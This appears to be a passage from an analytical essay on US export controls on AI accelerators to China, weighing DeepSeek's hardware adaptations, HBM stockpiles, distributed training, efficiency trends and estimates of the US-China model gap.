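| Number of chips | Models that need fewer operations | V3 needs about a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's operations per token | The lead of a developer who has more chips and uses the same methods |

Developers can compensate for slower links most easily in training, because they know in advance what data their software will send and can schedule other work during the transfers. The limit on the H800's NVLink was also mild. Even an unchanged program would take an estimated 12–24% longer than on H100s, and a developer could offset that by using roughly the same percentage of extra chips.

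A stricter limit would slow training much more. By the same calculation, cutting each accelerator's scale-up links to 50 GB/s would lengthen training by 76% for a model with vectors of 16,384 numbers, and by 154% for one with vectors of 7,168. The slowdown would be smaller for developers who avoided tensor parallelism. Still, DeepSeek's success with the H800 doesn't show that developers could adapt as easily to any limit on links.

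In decode, each token depends on the one before it, which leaves less work to schedule while data crosses the links. An operator can keep processors busy despite slow links by serving many users at once, but the links still limit how fast each user's answer arrives. This limit matters most for coding agents and reinforcement learning, where one long answer can hold up everything else.

Memory capacity was easy to save at first because caches and stored activations were so large. V4-Pro's cache for a million tokens now takes about 5 GB, while its weights take about 870 GB, enough to fill 11 H800s. For one conversation, compressing the cache further would free almost no memory. The weights can't shrink much either, because most are already stored in 4 bits.

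Slow memory is harder to work around. Developers can split a model across more accelerators, which read their shares of the weights in parallel, but this adds traffic between chips. A limit on each chip's bandwidth therefore increases the number of chips developers need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rest on the assumption that someone can stop buyers from pooling weaker chips, but provide no way to do it.

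Pooling works, but developers still have to obtain enough chips. Hunyuan-Large, for example, has 52 billion active parameters and reportedly trained on 7 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but its peak for dense 16-bit matrix operations is only 15% of the H100's. H20s running at half their peak would need 8.2 million chip-hours for this training run, or 68 days on 5,000 chips. H100s at 40% of their peak would need 1.5 million. Software made the run possible on H20s, but it would still have taken about five times as many chip-hours as on H100s.

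### Memory as a limit on the number of chips

Pooling weak chips also uses more memory. For each unit of arithmetic speed, Huawei's CloudMatrix384 uses about 2.3 times as much HBM as Nvidia's GB200 rack. This strengthens the case for controlling HBM, because a country needs more of it as it relies more on large numbers of weaker accelerators.

Grunewald and Akula estimate that Chinese manufacturers could make about 7 million HBM stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% packaging yield, that is enough for about 600,000 accelerators with roughly the H100's performance. They call the estimate highly uncertain.

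Models with smaller caches need less HBM, so a chipmaker could put four stacks on each accelerator instead of eight and build twice as many accelerators from the same supply of HBM. The extra accelerators would help with training and prefill, which are usually limited by arithmetic. They would do little for decode, because total memory bandwidth would stay the same. They would also require twice as many processors, which are scarce in China too.

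Stockpiles are a bigger problem for the controls. Chinese companies reportedly bought 6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung while the US was preparing the December 2024 rule, and 7 million more in the month between its announcement and the date it took effect. Those 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which use eight each. Several Taiwanese companies also reportedly shipped HBM loosely attached to simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. Grunewald and Akula argue that future US controls should take effect almost immediately after they are announced, but that would not recover the memory already in China.

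HBM also reaches China inside finished accelerators. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* (2026), by the US think tank IAPS, estimates that the January 2026 rule would allow sales of about 890,000 H200s. Together they would have about twice the memory bandwidth of all the accelerators China could build with its own 2026 HBM. IAPS expects sales at that level to raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline, and its inference capacity by even more. A strict limit on HBM stacks sold separately therefore achieves little if the US also licenses H200s in these numbers.

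### Low-communication training and limits on clusters

DiLoCo lets groups of accelerators train for hundreds of steps between exchanges, so slow connections between sites are much less of an obstacle. It doesn't remove the need for fast links within each group, which for a model of V3's size would contain at least 118 H800s, or about 15 servers. A rule that limits the links on each chip, as the 2022 rule did, would therefore still slow every group down.

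Limits on the size of a single site are easier to get around. Eight sites with 760 H100s each, about the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access, would have 6,080 in total. If splitting the run between eight groups raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.6, as the fitted formula for DiLoCo implies, the sites would do the work of about 3,800 H100s in one cluster. The rule counts linked data centres together, but DiLoCo can use an ordinary internet connection. To close this gap, regulators would have to count all the chips a developer uses, however slowly the sites communicate.

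Such a run remains hypothetical for the largest models. Covenant-72B, the largest dense model trained this way over the internet, used about an eighth of V3's compute.

### Who gains from greater efficiency

The supporters' argument depends on a simple ratio. A developer's effective compute is

chips × useful operations per chip × efficiency of its methods

A developer with six times as many chips as another keeps that sixfold advantage if both adopt the same better method.

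But reaching a fixed level of capability takes less compute over time for everyone. The RAND commentary estimates that the compute needed for a given performance has halved about every eight months for 12 years, or 18 times, a reduction by a factor of 262,000. At that rate, a training run like V3's, which took 54 days on 2,048 H800s in 2024, would take about a week on the same cluster in late 2026. Gupta and colleagues are therefore right that a hardware limit cannot keep a given capability out of reach for long. Supporters of the controls, however, mostly aim to keep a lead over China at any given time.

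The ratio does not hold for every method. Overlapping data exchanges with computation helps an H800 more than a chip whose links are already fast enough, so it narrows the gap between them. But it can only recover the time lost to the slow links. Once the exchanges are fully overlapped, further gains must come from methods that developers with faster chips can also use.

Some methods also spread more easily from DeepSeek to leading US companies than the other way, because DeepSeek publishes much of its engineering while those companies keep most of theirs private. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from a Washington think tank, says that US companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques without disclosing them, though others were new. If so, US companies, which are better supplied with hardware, can use both their own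 methods and DeepSeek's.

Critics reply that scarcity leads to better methods. The RAND commentary answers that scarcity also limits experiments, and that if having less compute produced more innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. The comparison is not very convincing, because start-ups also have less money and fewer staff. But DeepSeek doesn't support the critics' case well either, because it was not short of chips by the standards of 2022. According to CSIS, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other companies in China had as many.

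### Whether the controls caused the adaptation

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek say they avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's NVLink bandwidth is limited, and that they sent each token to at most four servers to suit the H800's combination of NVLink and network cards.

The four-server limit and training without tensor parallelism can also make sense on unrestricted chips. The limit reduces traffic over the network cards, which are no faster in H100 servers. The H100's NVLink is faster, so sending one copy of a token's data to a server and forwarding it there makes even more sense. Nvidia's engineers also trained V3 without tensor parallelism on GB200s, which have enough memory to do without it. DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit for V4, whose published weights carry traces of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. That fits the view that hardware caused the limit, but V4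 also uses fewer experts per token, which makes the limit less useful on any chip.

The controls explain smaller caches and shorter number formats even less well, because Google, OpenAI and Nvidia worked on the same savings with unrestricted chips. Zhao and colleagues say that Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time, although no open-source large model had used it before V3. DeepSeek adopted FP8 early, but Nvidia had built the feature for all its customers.

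DeepSeek's history may also explain its innovations. High-Flyer worked in high-frequency trading, where firms compete to react nanoseconds faster and write their own low-level software to do so. CSIS reports that US AI companies recruit engineers from that industry for this expertise. Amodei concludes that the controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations. This is a judgement, since nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited H100s. But the evidence suggests that the controls influenced a few decisions about how to divide the model among H800s, rather than the whole design.

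The controls have probably had more effect on Chinese hardware. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told China's leader Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies. They aimed to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. Whether the controls will speed up this effort enough to defeat their own purpose depends on how much China can produce.

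Rhodium Group estimates how many times more compute the US will have than Chinese companies, counting what they rent abroad:

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with remote access through US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement, with no H200 licences | 12 | 17 | 5 |

To test Huang's argument against these numbers, suppose that Chinese production grows quickly under strict controls and slowly without them, which is the assumption most favourable to him. The US would then have five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy, but a larger lead in 2027 under strict enforcement. For strict controls to leave the US worse off, Chinese production would have to grow faster than in Rhodium Group's optimistic case, or the effects would have to continue after 2030, when an independent Chinese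 industry could matter more.

### Unrestricted chips in the evidence

V3 is a poor test of adaptation to weak hardware because the H800 was not very weak. According to CSIS, US officials expected the 2022 rule to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a replacement. Nvidia instead made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s to slow their links, and the H800 needed only a minor redesign. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year both were legal. V3 is therefore evidence that developers can adapt to slower links, but not that they can do as well with much slower arithmetic.

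DeepSeek may also have had better chips. CSIS repeats SemiAnalysis' claim that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s, along with 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. DeepSeek would have had reason to hide any H100s, because Nvidia could never legally sell them in China. Much of V3's design suits chips with slow links, which suggests that it did run on H800s, but researchers could have developed its methods on other hardware.

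Tencent's case has the same weakness, because the claim that Hunyuan-Large was trained on H20s rests on the company's own statement. Gupta and colleagues examined the model's training code and found that the hardware was a recent Nvidia data-centre GPU, but could not identify which type. They also document that Tencent used A100s for an image model, and that researchers behind one of its video-game models used eight H100s.

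Huawei trains its models without Nvidia chips, and Pangu Ultra MoE needed about six times as many accelerators as V3 to train at the same speed. But this comparison does not test Chinese hardware alone. The RAND commentary reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of processor dies for Huawei in violation of the controls, and Huawei has mostly used memory from Samsung.

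Supporters of the controls face the same difficulty. They can attribute Chinese successes to smuggling, stockpiles and slow rule changes, but the US lead also developed while the controls leaked, so they can't infer from it how large the lead would be under strict enforcement or how well Chinese developers would cope.

Buyers' behavior may be better evidence than the models. According to reporting that CSIS cites, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while A800s and H800s were legal, which suggests that buyers lost little from the slower links. Since then, enough restricted chips have reached China to draw an estimated 1.5 gigawatts. If H20s and good software were a full replacement, fewer buyers would have risked buying restricted chips. Some may have wanted more chips of any kind, but that would also mean adaptation had not made up for the shortage.

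### The gap between US and Chinese models

In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is about 3 to 6 months behind the leading models, based on its slightly worse results than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the same model in 2026 and put it about 8 months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including tests of cybersecurity and software engineering, and developers could not have trained on two of the nine. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14.

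Comparisons of scores are less clear. Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7% gap between the best US and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6% gap in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

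Two months later, the gap looked much wider. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis' index. The best, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was 4 points, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the index to give more weight to private questions and complex agent tasks. Chinese models may have been further behind on such tasks all along than the older tests showed. On the new version of the index alone, the gap grew from 12 to 18 points in just over a month, as the best US score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

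The same ranking weakens the idea that Chinese companies are especially efficient. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 42 at $5.08. These costs depend on prices and on how many tokens each model uses, so they don't measure hardware efficiency directly. Still, OpenAI, a well-supplied company, offered a better result for less money, which is consistent with Amodei's argument.

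The lag is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer with a sixth of the compute needs

8 × log₂ 6 ≈ 21 months

to catch up with today's leading model through better methods alone. With Amodei's guess that efficiency improves fourfold each year, it takes about 16 months. Chinese developers have usually needed about seven. They may concentrate their chips on fewer projects, copy published methods, or train on the answers of US models, a practice called distillation. National totals also say little about how many chips went into any one model. Whatever the reason, a sixfold lead in compute has not produced an equally large lead in capability.

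### Signs of a compute shortage

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek attribute the small size of V3's cluster to policy and regulation, but don't say which policies, or whether these were American or Chinese. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that his team knew how to train better models but lacked the computing power, according to Liu (2026), in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*.

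In November DeepSeek began to limit free use of its app and website. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) describes notices that gave a lack of computing power as the reason. Some users reached their daily limit in less than two hours, and the maximum message length fell to about 40,000 characters. The service had also failed at least five times since the start of October, once for five hours.

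These limits came two months after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, its model with the smallest cache. In that time, weekly use of the model on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many AI providers, rose from 15.8 trillion to 59.2 trillion tokens. Other companies may have served some of those requests, so the figures don't measure the load on DeepSeek's machines. But they fit the supporters' view that people use more AI when it gets cheaper, and that efficiency therefore doesn't end the need for chips.

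The limits are weaker evidence about the controls. Demand that almost quadruples in two months would strain most companies, and DeepSeek had no subscription that let its heaviest app users pay for more. It reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, so money was probably not the main obstacle, but new data centres take time to build even where chips are freely available.

The shortage extends beyond DeepSeek. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports that several Chinese developers are releasing new models more slowly and looking to applications and agent software for growth. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month gap would be only slightly larger than CAISI's estimate for V4-Pro and well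 within the range Epoch AI has measured since 2023.
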